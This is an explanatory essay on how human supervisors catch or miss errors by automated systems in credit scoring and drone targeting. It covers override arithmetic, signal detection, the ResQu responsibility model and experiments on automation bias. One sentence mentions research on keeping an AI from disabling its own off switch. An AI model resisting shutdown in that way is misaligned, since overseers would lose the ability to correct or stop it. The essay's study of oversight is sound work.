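# Human override of automated misclassification in credit scoring and drone targeting

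## The wrong age and the misidentified civilian

Lenders use automated systems to classify people as creditworthy or not, and armed forces use them to classify people as combatants or civilians. These systems sometimes make mistakes, called misclassifications, which can lead to a person being denied a loan or killed. The usual remedy is a human supervisor who sees the system's output and has the authority to change or stop it. An override occurs when the supervisor replaces or blocks the output, whether or not it was wrong.

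In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave two examples of mistakes a human supervisor is meant to catch. In the first, a credit scoring system classes an adult as ineligible for credit because someone entered the applicant's age incorrectly, and a person might notice the error from the applicant's photograph. In the second, the computer vision system on an armed drone mistakes a civilian for a combatant, and "it is hoped" that the human operator will notice and override the system.

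Both examples illustrate the first of two functions that Rahwan gives the human, spotting and correcting misbehaviour by an otherwise autonomous system. The second is to be accountable. If someone will bear the consequences of mistakes, the public has grounds for trust and that person has a reason to keep mistakes few. The accountable person may be close to the machine, like a drone operator, or far from it, like a programmer of a self-driving car. Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative until there is a way to punish algorithms. But an operator who had no real chance of recognising the civilian can still take the blame for the death, whether or not the law holds them responsible, so the presence of an accountable person is poor evidence that anyone is correcting errors.

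Rahwan's own doubt about the arrangement is that a single expert can pursue goals everyone shares, such as landing a plane safely, but cannot settle how a society should trade security against privacy. Most of the essay is about this larger problem, and it does not discuss further whether the expert will notice the error.

### How an application becomes a refusal

A credit score starts with other people's accounts. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's manual whose text dates from March 2007, a modeller normally takes at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. Statistical analysis picks out the facts that separate good accounts from bad, and the modeller gives each possible answer a number of points. A new application then goes through these steps:

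1. The applicant or a clerk enters facts such as income, length of employment and time at the current address, and the lender may fetch a report from a credit bureau. A person can check the entries here, against a document or by asking.
2. Software finds each answer in the scoring table and adds up the points. The arithmetic can be perfect while the facts are wrong.
3. The software compares the total with a cut-off that the bank has chosen by weighing extra revenue against extra losses. Where a high score means low risk, the bank lends at or above the cut-off and refuses below it.
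4. Some banks use a band of scores in place of a single line, and staff review the applicants who fall inside it.
5. Management can override the result, in either direction.

A supervisor who reviews applications in the step 4 band may never see the error in Rahwan's example, because the band selects close calls. A grossly wrong age may push the score far below the band, or stop the application before anyone calculates a score, and in either case the file does not reach a reviewer. The remaining place to correct the error is step 5, where a supervisor can override the cut-off. The FDIC says that such an override brings in information the scoring system does not consider, and that banks should use overrides with considerable caution because a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off.

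How much a wrong age matters depends on how the lender uses age. The CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, which apply to US lenders, allow two main uses of age in automated scoring. A lender may check that the applicant is legally able to enter a contract. A statistically sound scoring system may also use age as a predictor, provided that it treats applicants aged 62 and over at least as favourably as younger ones. Some lenders also keep separate scorecards for different age groups, such as one for applicants in their twenties or younger.

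Checking an applicant's photograph catches the age errors that are easiest to catch by other means. Suppose a clerk enters a birth year of 1987 as 2017. In 2026, the software treats the applicant as a nine-year-old and refuses the loan. This is roughly Rahwan's case. A glance at a photograph would reveal the error, but so would a line of code that flags applicants under eighteen. If the clerk instead enters 1997, the software treats a 39-year-old as a 29-year-old, may use the wrong scorecard, and produces a somewhat inaccurate score. Few people could spot that error from a passport photograph.

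There may also be no photograph. The US rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR, generally requires a bank to obtain a date of birth before it opens an account, but photo identification is only one way the bank may verify the customer's identity. It may instead compare the customer's details with those held by a credit bureau or a public database, which would expose even the ten-year error if the other record is right. The bank may do this within a reasonable time after the account opens, so an applicant whom the software has already turned down may never be checked.

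There may also be nobody to look at the application. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, reported that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 required no human involvement on the company's side, from the first rate request to funding (or to approval, for car and home-equity loans). That figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person saw, and Rahwan's applicant was refused.

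### How a video feed becomes a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's doctrine on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that forces might engage. A camera can record a man carrying something long and thin, but whether he is working for the enemy must be inferred from the image and whatever else is known.

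First, drones and satellites collect images, and software marks and labels the objects in them. The Pentagon set up Project Maven for this purpose in 2017. The programme used computer vision to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An analyst who sees the footage can reject a label at this point. Next, part of the force nominates the target and explains how it relates to the effect the commander wants. Other staff can question that reasoning or ask what supports the label.

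A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons and forces, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment after the strike. The commander can refuse a strike in the decision phase, and the crew can hold fire during execution.

So on paper several people have a chance to save the civilian, but one piece of software now covers much of the targeting process. Maven, as Al-Monitor (2026) describes it, combines sensor data with satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops, turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, and presents a commander with options. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Tamara Rozouvan writes that she understands from conversations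 in May 2026 with the company behind Maven's software that a human operator can approve a target and the system can then connect sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. If an army used the software that way, with no other review, that approval would be the only chance to object.

A decision support system is software that recommends a classification or an action to a person who formally decides. The human is in the loop if nothing happens until that person approves, and on the loop if the system acts unless a person stops it. (Rahwan uses "human in the loop" more broadly, to include people who label training images or mark an email as spam.) Rahwan leaves open which arrangement the drone has. The difference matters because an operator who is unsure and does nothing spares the civilian when in the loop, but lets the drone kill him when on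 the loop.

### Where the two cases part

A mistyped age is an input error. Someone gives the system a wrong or outdated fact, and the system processes it as designed. The applicant knows the correct age and a passport shows it, so comparing the record with the passport settles the matter. Misidentifying a civilian is a recognition error. The system misreads correct sensor data, for example by taking a farmer's tool for a rifle. The supervisor has no document to check the result against, and has to look at the scene and interpret it differently from the system, whose label is already on the screen. Either kind of error can occur in credit scoring or drone targeting. For example, an old entry in a target database for a building that has since changed hands is an input error.

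A supervisor can do much more with independent information, meaning evidence that comes from outside the system's own data. The photograph is independent of the typed age. The applicant is another independent source, and under the CFPB rules a lender that considers credit history must, on request, also consider information the applicant presents to show that the history is misleading. A drone operator may have only the video that the vision system has already processed, and dust or distance that obscures the picture for the software probably obscures it for the operator too. A radio report from nearby troops would help. But independence is harder to judge when a system combines many feeds, because a second report on the display may already have contributed to the label the operator is trying to check.

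Time pressure only partly separates credit scoring from drone targeting. A lender can usually hold an application for a day with little harm, and some strikes also leave days for checking. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets of opportunity. A man whom a drone happens to film is a target of opportunity, and may be out of sight in a minute. Planned strikes can also be rushed when there are many of them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have chosen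 some targets long before.

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a few days later, though the applicant may have lost a house purchase in the meantime. The bank can also find errors by reviewing old refusals. A wrong approval is harder to undo once the borrower has spent the money. A death cannot be undone, so overriding a drone's targeting error helps the misidentified civilian only if it happens before the weapon hits. A later investigation can at best protect someone else.

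An applicant refused a loan because of a mistyped age usually finds out about the refusal, knows their own age and wants the loan. The person best able to identify the error therefore also has the strongest motive to report it, and the bank's supervisor only has to take the applicant's call and be willing to check. An applicant who never learns that the typed age was the reason is in a weaker position. A civilian misidentified as a target does not know that the label exists and so cannot contest it before the strike, though relatives may complain afterwards.

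The drone operator has the harder task on all five counts, so success with the credit file is a risky basis for confidence about the drone. However, a clerk working through hundreds of small loans has little reason to dwell on any of them. An operator who knows that a life depends on the answer may look harder, though that may not be enough.

### What can go wrong with the supervisor

Rahwan's phrase "it is hoped" is accurate, since the essay offers no evidence that the operator will notice the error. The research it cites there is about keeping an AI from disabling its own off switch, but a working switch doesn't help if the operator believes the wrong label. Law and policy often treat this hope as a safeguard. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines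 are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's shortcomings by adding a human to the decision.

The best-known reason the hope might fail is automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. It causes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the supervisor follows a wrong output, as when the software labels a man with a rake as a combatant and the operator fires. In an omission error, the supervisor fails to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a child walks into the frame, the software draws no box around her, and the operator, who is used to watching the boxes, does not see her.

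Not every missed error is automation bias. If a label has been right 99 times in 100 in similar conditions and the video is ambiguous, an operator can reasonably trust the label, but the person mislabeled in the hundredth case still dies. Better information might have saved that person, but better training or more willpower would not have.

Supervisors can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's output when following it would have been better. A loan officer who remembers the nine-year-old applicant might start approving people the software had rightly rejected. Those approvals also count as overrides, so a bank that counts overrides learns only how often its staff disagree with the software. It has to check whether the staff or the software was right to learn whether the disagreement helps.

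## When an override makes decisions better

Overrides help only if the supervisor can recognise and stop errors, and does not reverse too many correct outputs.

### What a supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions a supervisor must meet to reduce it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

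Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores what the person does. A loan officer who can reverse a refusal has causal power, but one who can only add notes that nobody reads has a pseudo-option. A drone operator in the loop can stop a strike by withholding approval. An operator on the loop has to abort the strike in time, and may not manage to press the button if there is only a split second to do it.

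Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would avert it. The knowledge need not be perfect. An officer holding the applicant's passport can correct any mistyped age. An officer who sees only the typed form will notice an age of nine, but not that a 39-year-old was entered as 29. The drone operator may know how to abort and still have no reason to think that this man is a farmer.

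Self-control means the person can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A loan officer on the three-hundredth file of the day may also lose focus, even with the passport on the desk. A person can act very quickly and still have self-control. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures someone, as having made a real decision. Time pressure mainly undermines the first two conditions, because it leaves too little time to understand the scene or to act.

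The last condition is that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests appropriate weight. An officer who reverses approvals for applicants of a disliked ethnic group does not meet it, however well informed. Ordinary jobs can also produce the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings and also to invite only the best candidates. These goals conflict if correcting the ranking means inviting people who look weaker. A loan officer with a sales target has a similar conflict, as does a drone operator whose unit is judged by the number of targets it hits. Paperwork can also create a conflict, because someone who must justify every override in a report may let a doubtful output stand.

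On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. That ties together the two functions Rahwan gave the human. An operator who could not have recognised the civilian did not correct the error and is not morally responsible for missing it either, so the arrangement has failed at both. (Sterz and colleagues do not offer this as a definition of legal responsibility, which varies between legal systems.)

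*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), defines effective oversight by its result rather than by the supervisor's qualities. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The framework also breaks the four conditions into more practical questions. It divides epistemic access into whether the relevant information is available, whether the supervisor notices it, and whether the supervisor interprets it correctly. This helps to locate a failure. If the passport is missing from the file, the bank needs to obtain it, but if it is in the file and only appears on the fourth screen, the bank needs to improve the display. A better display may not help a drone operator who sees the long thin object and mistakes it for a rifle, because the failure is in interpretation.

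For intervention, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the supervisor can act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and whether the action is feasible given its cost and the time left. They also divide oversight into several layers. One person checks single outputs in real time, others look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. An analyst who finds forty applicants with recorded ages under ten among one month's refusals can fix the data entry form, even if no loan officer noticed any of them. The same analysis of drone footage might reveal that the software keeps mistaking rakes for rifles, which would help protect other farmers but would come too late for those already killed.

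Neither framework specifies how good a supervisor has to be. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge vague because the required level varies with the setting. Simple arithmetic can provide part of the answer.

### Errors fixed and errors created

Suppose that a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. The supervisor's catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor overrides. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor overrides. Out of *N* cases, *eN* are wrong, and the supervisor fixes *ehN* of them. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are right, and the supervisor spoils (1 − *e*)*fN* of those. Overriding therefore reduces the number of errors only if

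**e·h > (1 − e)·f**

This assumes two classes, so reversing a wrong output always gives the right one. With more than two classes, as with credit limits, a supervisor can replace one wrong output with another, so the benefit is smaller.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In the first column, a loan officer uses only the application form to review 10,000 automated decisions, 1% of which are wrong. In the second, the officer also has an identity document. In the third, a drone operator reviews 1,000 nominated targets, 10% of whom are civilians.

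| | Loans, form only | Loans, with identity document | Nominated targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate (h) | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| False override rate (f) | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Errors fixed | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Errors created | 99 | about 10 | 45 |
| Wrong after review | 139 | about 20 | 115 |

The officer in the first column corrects 60 of the 100 wrong decisions but also overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, which adds 99 errors. The bank therefore ends up with 39 more errors than it would have without the overrides. With the identity document, overrides instead leave it with about 80 fewer errors, and most of the improvement comes from the lower false override rate.

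Dividing both sides of the inequality by *e·f* shows that the catch rate must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the false override rate. That factor is 99 for a system that is wrong 1% of the time and 999 for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. As a system gets better, its supervisor therefore has to be more selective to avoid making decisions worse.

A bank can make the task easier by choosing which files the officer sees, and Sterz and colleagues list such preselection among the design features that can help. Suppose a simple check for odd entries flags 500 of the 10,000 files, which contain 80 of the 100 errors. The officer from the first column, with the same catch rate and false override rate, now fixes 48 errors and creates about four.

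In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest two possible standards of success: the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The inequality tests the first standard, which people can fail in practice. In their experiment, doctors and final-year medical students averaged 81% correct with a system that was right 90% of the time. A supervisor can meet the second standard and still make decisions worse than the system would alone, which is a reason to remove the supervisor.

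### When one kind of error is worse

Few people would think a lost target as bad as a civilian's death, but a simple count of errors treats them as equal. By that count, the drone operator in the table does harm, because the overrides save 30 civilians but let 45 valid targets get away. If a civilian's death counts *k* times as much as a lost target, the overrides are worthwhile when *k* is more than 1.5 (30*k* > 45).

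"Worthwhile" here only means better than letting all 1,000 strikes go ahead. The operator still approves strikes on 70 of the 100 misidentified civilians, which may be reason enough not to use the system. A lost target may also go on to kill people, and *k* has to reflect that risk.

Banks can do the same calculation. If all 10,000 decisions in the first column were refusals, the officer gives loans to 60 people who should have had them and to 99 who should not. The overrides are worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than 1.65 times as much harm as a bad loan. The bank and the applicant may well disagree about whether it does, since the bank bears most of the loss on a bad loan and the applicant most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

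### Overriding with nothing to go on

Now suppose the loan officer sees only the word "refuse". Wrong and right refusals look the same on the screen, so the officer can reverse a larger share of the wrong ones only by luck, and on average *h* equals *f*. The two cancel out of the inequality, leaving *e* > 1 − *e*. Overriding reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time, and the bank would do better to replace such a system than to supervise it.

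Overriding at random is not the best policy even when one kind of error is worse than the other. A drone operator who rejects 30% of nominations at random spares 30 civilians and loses 270 valid targets, which is worthwhile only if a civilian death is more than nine times as bad as a lost target. In that case, rejecting every nomination is better still.

Even without independent information about a case, supervisors can usually catch some errors. A loan officer who can read the application knows that an age of nine on a car loan form must be a mistake. A drone operator watching the same video as the software may interpret the scene differently, but when the video leads both to the same error, the catch rate falls towards the false override rate.

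Reviewers who form their own opinions can still make decisions worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, gives a hypothetical example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors substitute their own diagnosis whenever they disagree with the system, 200 out of 1,000 patients get a wrong diagnosis, compared with 100 if the doctors never intervene. A less accurate person can still improve on a more accurate system, but only by accepting its decision in most disagreements and overriding it where the evidence against it is strongest.

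### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which has long been used to study tasks such as reading radar screens, distinguishes between how well a supervisor can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily the supervisor overrides. The theory assumes that every output gives the supervisor some impression that it may be wrong. Wrong outputs mostly give stronger impressions than right ones, so the strengths of the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for each group. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' peaks, in standard deviations. The threshold is the strength of impression above which the supervisor overrides.

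Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to the oversight of AI. They define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as the tendency to report an error given the perceived evidence for one. "Bias" here means only where a person's threshold for reporting an error lies, and that threshold can be sensible. They extend the approach to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can identify errors. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect both sensitivity and response bias.

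With equally wide bell curves, sensitivity follows from the two rates:

**d′ = z(h) − z(f)**

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The loan officer with only a form has a sensitivity of about 2.6, the officer with the identity document about 4.4, and the drone operator about 1.1. When sensitivity is zero, the catch rate equals the false override rate, as it does for the officer who sees only the word "refuse".

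The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula. In simplified form, a supervisor should override when the evidence is more likely to arise from a wrong output than from a right one by a factor of at least

**(share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)**

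For the loan decisions, with equal costs, that factor is 99. The officer with only the form overrides at a factor of about 14, which is much too low. If the same officer waited for a factor of 99, the catch rate would drop from 60% to about 31% and the false override rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The officer would then fix 31 errors and create about 11. Overriding less can therefore turn a supervisor's net harm into a net benefit, though even at this best threshold the officer misses more than two thirds of the errors.

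In targeting, the threshold moves the other way because killing a civilian is worse than losing a valid target. The drone operator's rates of 30% and 5% are the best that someone with that sensitivity can achieve if a civilian's death counts as about 2.7 lost targets. The operator's decisions imply this weighting, though the operator may never have thought about it. If a death counts as nine lost targets, the same operator should override far more often, sparing about 71 of the 100 civilians and losing about 259 of the 900 valid targets.

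An accuracy score does not show this choice. Two operators could each leave 115 errors in 1,000 nominations, even if one's overrides spared 30 civilians and let 45 targets go while the other's spared 10 and let 25 go. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the similar point that the design of AI advice can shift people's threshold without changing their accuracy, even when they are experts in the subject.

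### Why a good system earns deference

A supervisor with some independent information should still take the system's output into account. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) shows that when a system labels objects as target or not, a rational operator uses a different threshold for each label and needs less evidence to agree with the system than to contradict it. The gap between the thresholds widens as the system gets more reliable.

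Suppose the software labels a man as a combatant, but the operator sees him stooping along a row of plants in a way that is 20 times as likely for a civilian as for a combatant. If such labels are right 90% of the time, this observation lowers the odds that he is a combatant from 9:1 to 9:20, so there is a 69% chance that he is a civilian. If the labels are right 99% of the time, the odds fall from 99:1 to 99:20, and the chance that he is a civilian is only 17%. An operator who considered killing a civilian and sparing a combatant equally bad would hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second, and would kill a civilian in about one in six cases like the second.

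That reasoning is unbiased, but it may be wrong because the two possible errors are not equally harmful. An operator who considers a death worse than about five lost targets should hold fire even with the 99% system. The calculation is also wrong if the operator has been told the system is 99% right but it is much less reliable on farmland, or if the operator's evidence and the software's label come from the same misleading pixels.

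Douer and Meyer use this kind of rational operator to measure how much of the outcome is really the human's doing. Their responsibility score runs from 0 to 100%. It is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the system's classification is known:

**responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)**

*Y* is the system's label, *Z* is what finally happens to the object, and *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the operator always follows the label, an observer can predict the outcome exactly from the label, and the score is zero. If the operator's decisions have nothing to do with the label, the score is 100%. If the system labels half of all objects as targets and the operator overrides one in twenty target labels and one in twenty non-target labels, the score is about 29%.

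They applied the model to a weapon system that detects and classifies objects while a human decides whether to engage. In their main numerical example, one object in five is a real target, and the operator and the system's designers put the same values on the possible outcomes. The figures assume that the operator has full authority to override and uses it perfectly. The operator's responsibility is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive, because the operator can improve little on the system's classifications. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's responsibility is between 40% and 60% if both are good at telling targets from other objects. It is between 60% and 80% if both are poor at it, because a weak system adds little to what the operator can already see.

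An operator who is worse than the system at telling targets from civilians may still have good reason to overrule it if the operator's values differ from the designers'. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility is under 10% if their thresholds are similar. It rises to between 40% and 50% if the operator's threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the system's, which can happen when the operator gives much more weight to avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did.

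The score measures the operator's influence, whether or not that influence is useful. An operator who decided every strike by tossing a coin would score 100%. The model also assumes that the operator's information is unrelated to the system's errors, that the operator knows exactly how good the system is, and that time does not matter. Because it ignores time, the model gives the same score to an operator in the loop and one on the loop, although hesitation has opposite results in the two roles. The model also assumes perfect rationality, which Douer and Meyer call a best case.

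Even so, the model shows that as targeting software improves, an operator can satisfy the usual demand for a human in the loop and do the job properly, yet have almost no effect on who dies. The operator can still take the blame. Douer and Meyer conclude that humans have a significant share in the outcome only when they add something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgement about what to do.

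### Telling reliance from bias

A missed error does not by itself prove automation bias. An operator is biased if they give a label more weight than its reliability justifies, and the drone operator who fires on the 17% chance has not done so. To identify bias, an investigator needs to know what the operator could see, how reliable the system was in those conditions and how much harm each mistake would have done. A single civilian death provides none of this information, but a long record of decisions might, if someone later established which labels were wrong.

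Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people disagree about the correct outcome for some tasks, such as selecting job candidates fairly. This makes it hard to show that a supervisor was unduly influenced by the system, and they conclude that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias.

The inequality leaves out the attention that checking demands of the supervisor. If checking an identity document takes two minutes, checking all 10,000 applications takes about 333 hours, or 3.7 hours for each of the 90 errors fixed. A loan officer with other work to do might reasonably skim. Sterz and colleagues accept that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. They add that if nothing bad happens for some time, people can slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness and stop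 gathering the information they would need to recognise an error.

The same officer can move from reasonable reliance to bias over a career. An officer may start by skimming because errors are rare, and a year later fail to react to a passport that is open on the screen and shows a different birth year from the form. No sensible threshold explains the second failure, because the evidence was easy to check and close to conclusive. Experiments can separate the two cases more cleanly than a bank can, because the experimenter decides how reliable the system is and which outputs are wrong, and knows what information each participant had.

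## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

In the founding experiment, reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), pilots in a flight simulator faced an engine fire. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the electronic checklist shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Since a quarter of pilots made this error without the electronic checklist, it probably accounts for about two thirds of the errors among those who used it.

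The result did not show why the pilots erred. Some may never have looked at the instruments, while others may have looked and believed the checklist anyway.

### Silent failures and wrong directives

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then studied omission and commission errors separately. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six directives that the gauges or map contradicted.

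Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, catching 59%, while students without it missed only 0.18. Wrong directives led to more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, catching 35%, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. The aid itself was right on 88, so the students' supervision added less than one correct response per 100 events. Skitka's averages imply that the students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but responded wrongly to about five of the 88 events it handled correctly. Some of those five errors were probably slips rather than decisions to overrule the aid.

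In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs shared the job, with the co-pilot also doing multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. Participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that, perhaps because both members relied on the same aid or on each other. The same could happen when several officers approve a strike from one display.

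### Why people stop checking

Two findings count against the explanation that automation bias occurs because people shift their attention to another task. The joystick task was continuous, so students with the aid could have left the gauges to it and concentrated on the target. But they tracked the target no better than students without the aid, and found the work just as difficult. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in people doing one task at a time, such as reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) or looking for cancer on scans.

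Another explanation is that people use the system's answer as a shortcut instead of gathering and weighing the evidence. Skitka tested whether people also discount contrary evidence once they have it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they favoured neither source, and they mostly followed whichever was more reliable, although some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

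Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to look. The students, however, did not have to do most of a supervisor's work, because the scenario pointed out the conflict and gave a number for each source. Jovchevski and colleagues also note earlier work by Skitka and others in which belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance, even though contrary information was easy to get.

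They therefore distinguish weak automation bias, where someone follows the system without checking readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where someone follows it despite knowing of that evidence. A loan officer shows the weak form by trusting the typed age without opening the passport, and the strong form by reading the date of birth in the passport and still trusting the typed age. A third possibility is that the officer looks at the date but doesn't take it in.

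Checking also takes effort, and some errors are harder to find than others. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one set, by Matzen and colleagues, people looking for objects in images found it harder to notice that an AI had missed a target than that it had marked something wrongly. A wrong mark shows a person where to look, whereas finding a missed target means searching the whole image. Skitka's students, by contrast, caught more of the silent failures, perhaps because they had only a few gauges and a map to watch. A drone operator looking for a child whom the software has not marked has a task closer to that of Matzen's participants.

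Even a person who notices an error may leave it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, so better evidence alone would not have fixed the problem.

Trust builds up with experience. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, attribute both automation bias and complacency to overtrust, and use learned carelessness to explain how overtrust grows. An experiment by Nourani and colleagues, included in Romeo and Conti's review, supports part of this account. It varied whether 116 people first saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while the others underestimated it. Another study in the review, by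 Duan and colleagues, suggests that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do between human colleagues. A drone crew that trusted an old system might therefore trust a new one that nobody has tested on farmland.

People's stated views of a system can be a poor guide to how they use it. Skitka's students underestimated the aid, judging about 82% of its directives to be right when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it anyway. In a study of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the system. Operators' stated trust in the software is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will catch its errors.

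### Why a more reliable system can lower the catch rate

When a system makes fewer errors, each check by its supervisor is less likely to find one. With 1% of decisions wrong, the bank in the earlier example spent 3.7 hours on checking for each error fixed. If only 0.1% were wrong, the same checks would take 37 hours per error. An officer who handles 50 files a day would then encounter an error about once a month instead of every other day.

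The officer also learns only about the errors that someone catches. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong. In 1,000 files, an officer who catches 60% of the errors sees six, while one who catches 20% sees only two. The system therefore looks more reliable to the less careful officer, who may then check even less. In Skitka's data, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors. This fits the account, but the correlation doesn't show whether they checked more because they were suspicious or became suspicious by checking.

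Romeo and Conti, drawing on Lyell and Coiera, describe the same paradox, in which people trust automation more and examine its output less critically as it becomes more accurate. Some of that deference is rational, as in Douer and Meyer's model.

A supervisor can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through if the system makes fewer errors. The share of all cases in which an error survives review is *e*(1 − *h*), where *e* is the system's error rate and *h* is the share of errors the supervisor catches. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, 40 survive in every 1,000 cases. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and the supervisor catches only 20%, eight survive. Even if the supervisor of the better system caught none, only ten would survive, so switching to it can make things worse only if the supervisor used to catch more than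 90%. An army or bank that buys better software can therefore expect fewer errors to survive review, provided that the software is as accurate in use as it was in testing. If its accuracy drops in new conditions, its supervisors are out of practice at catching errors.

### Newer systems and expert users

Trained professionals also show automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include the help given by correct ones.

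Experience usually reduces automation bias, and Romeo and Conti call it the most critical protective factor. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with training in wound care agreed with fewer of the system's wrong recommendations. The benefit may depend on the kind of error, though. Among Dratsch's radiologists, experience reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

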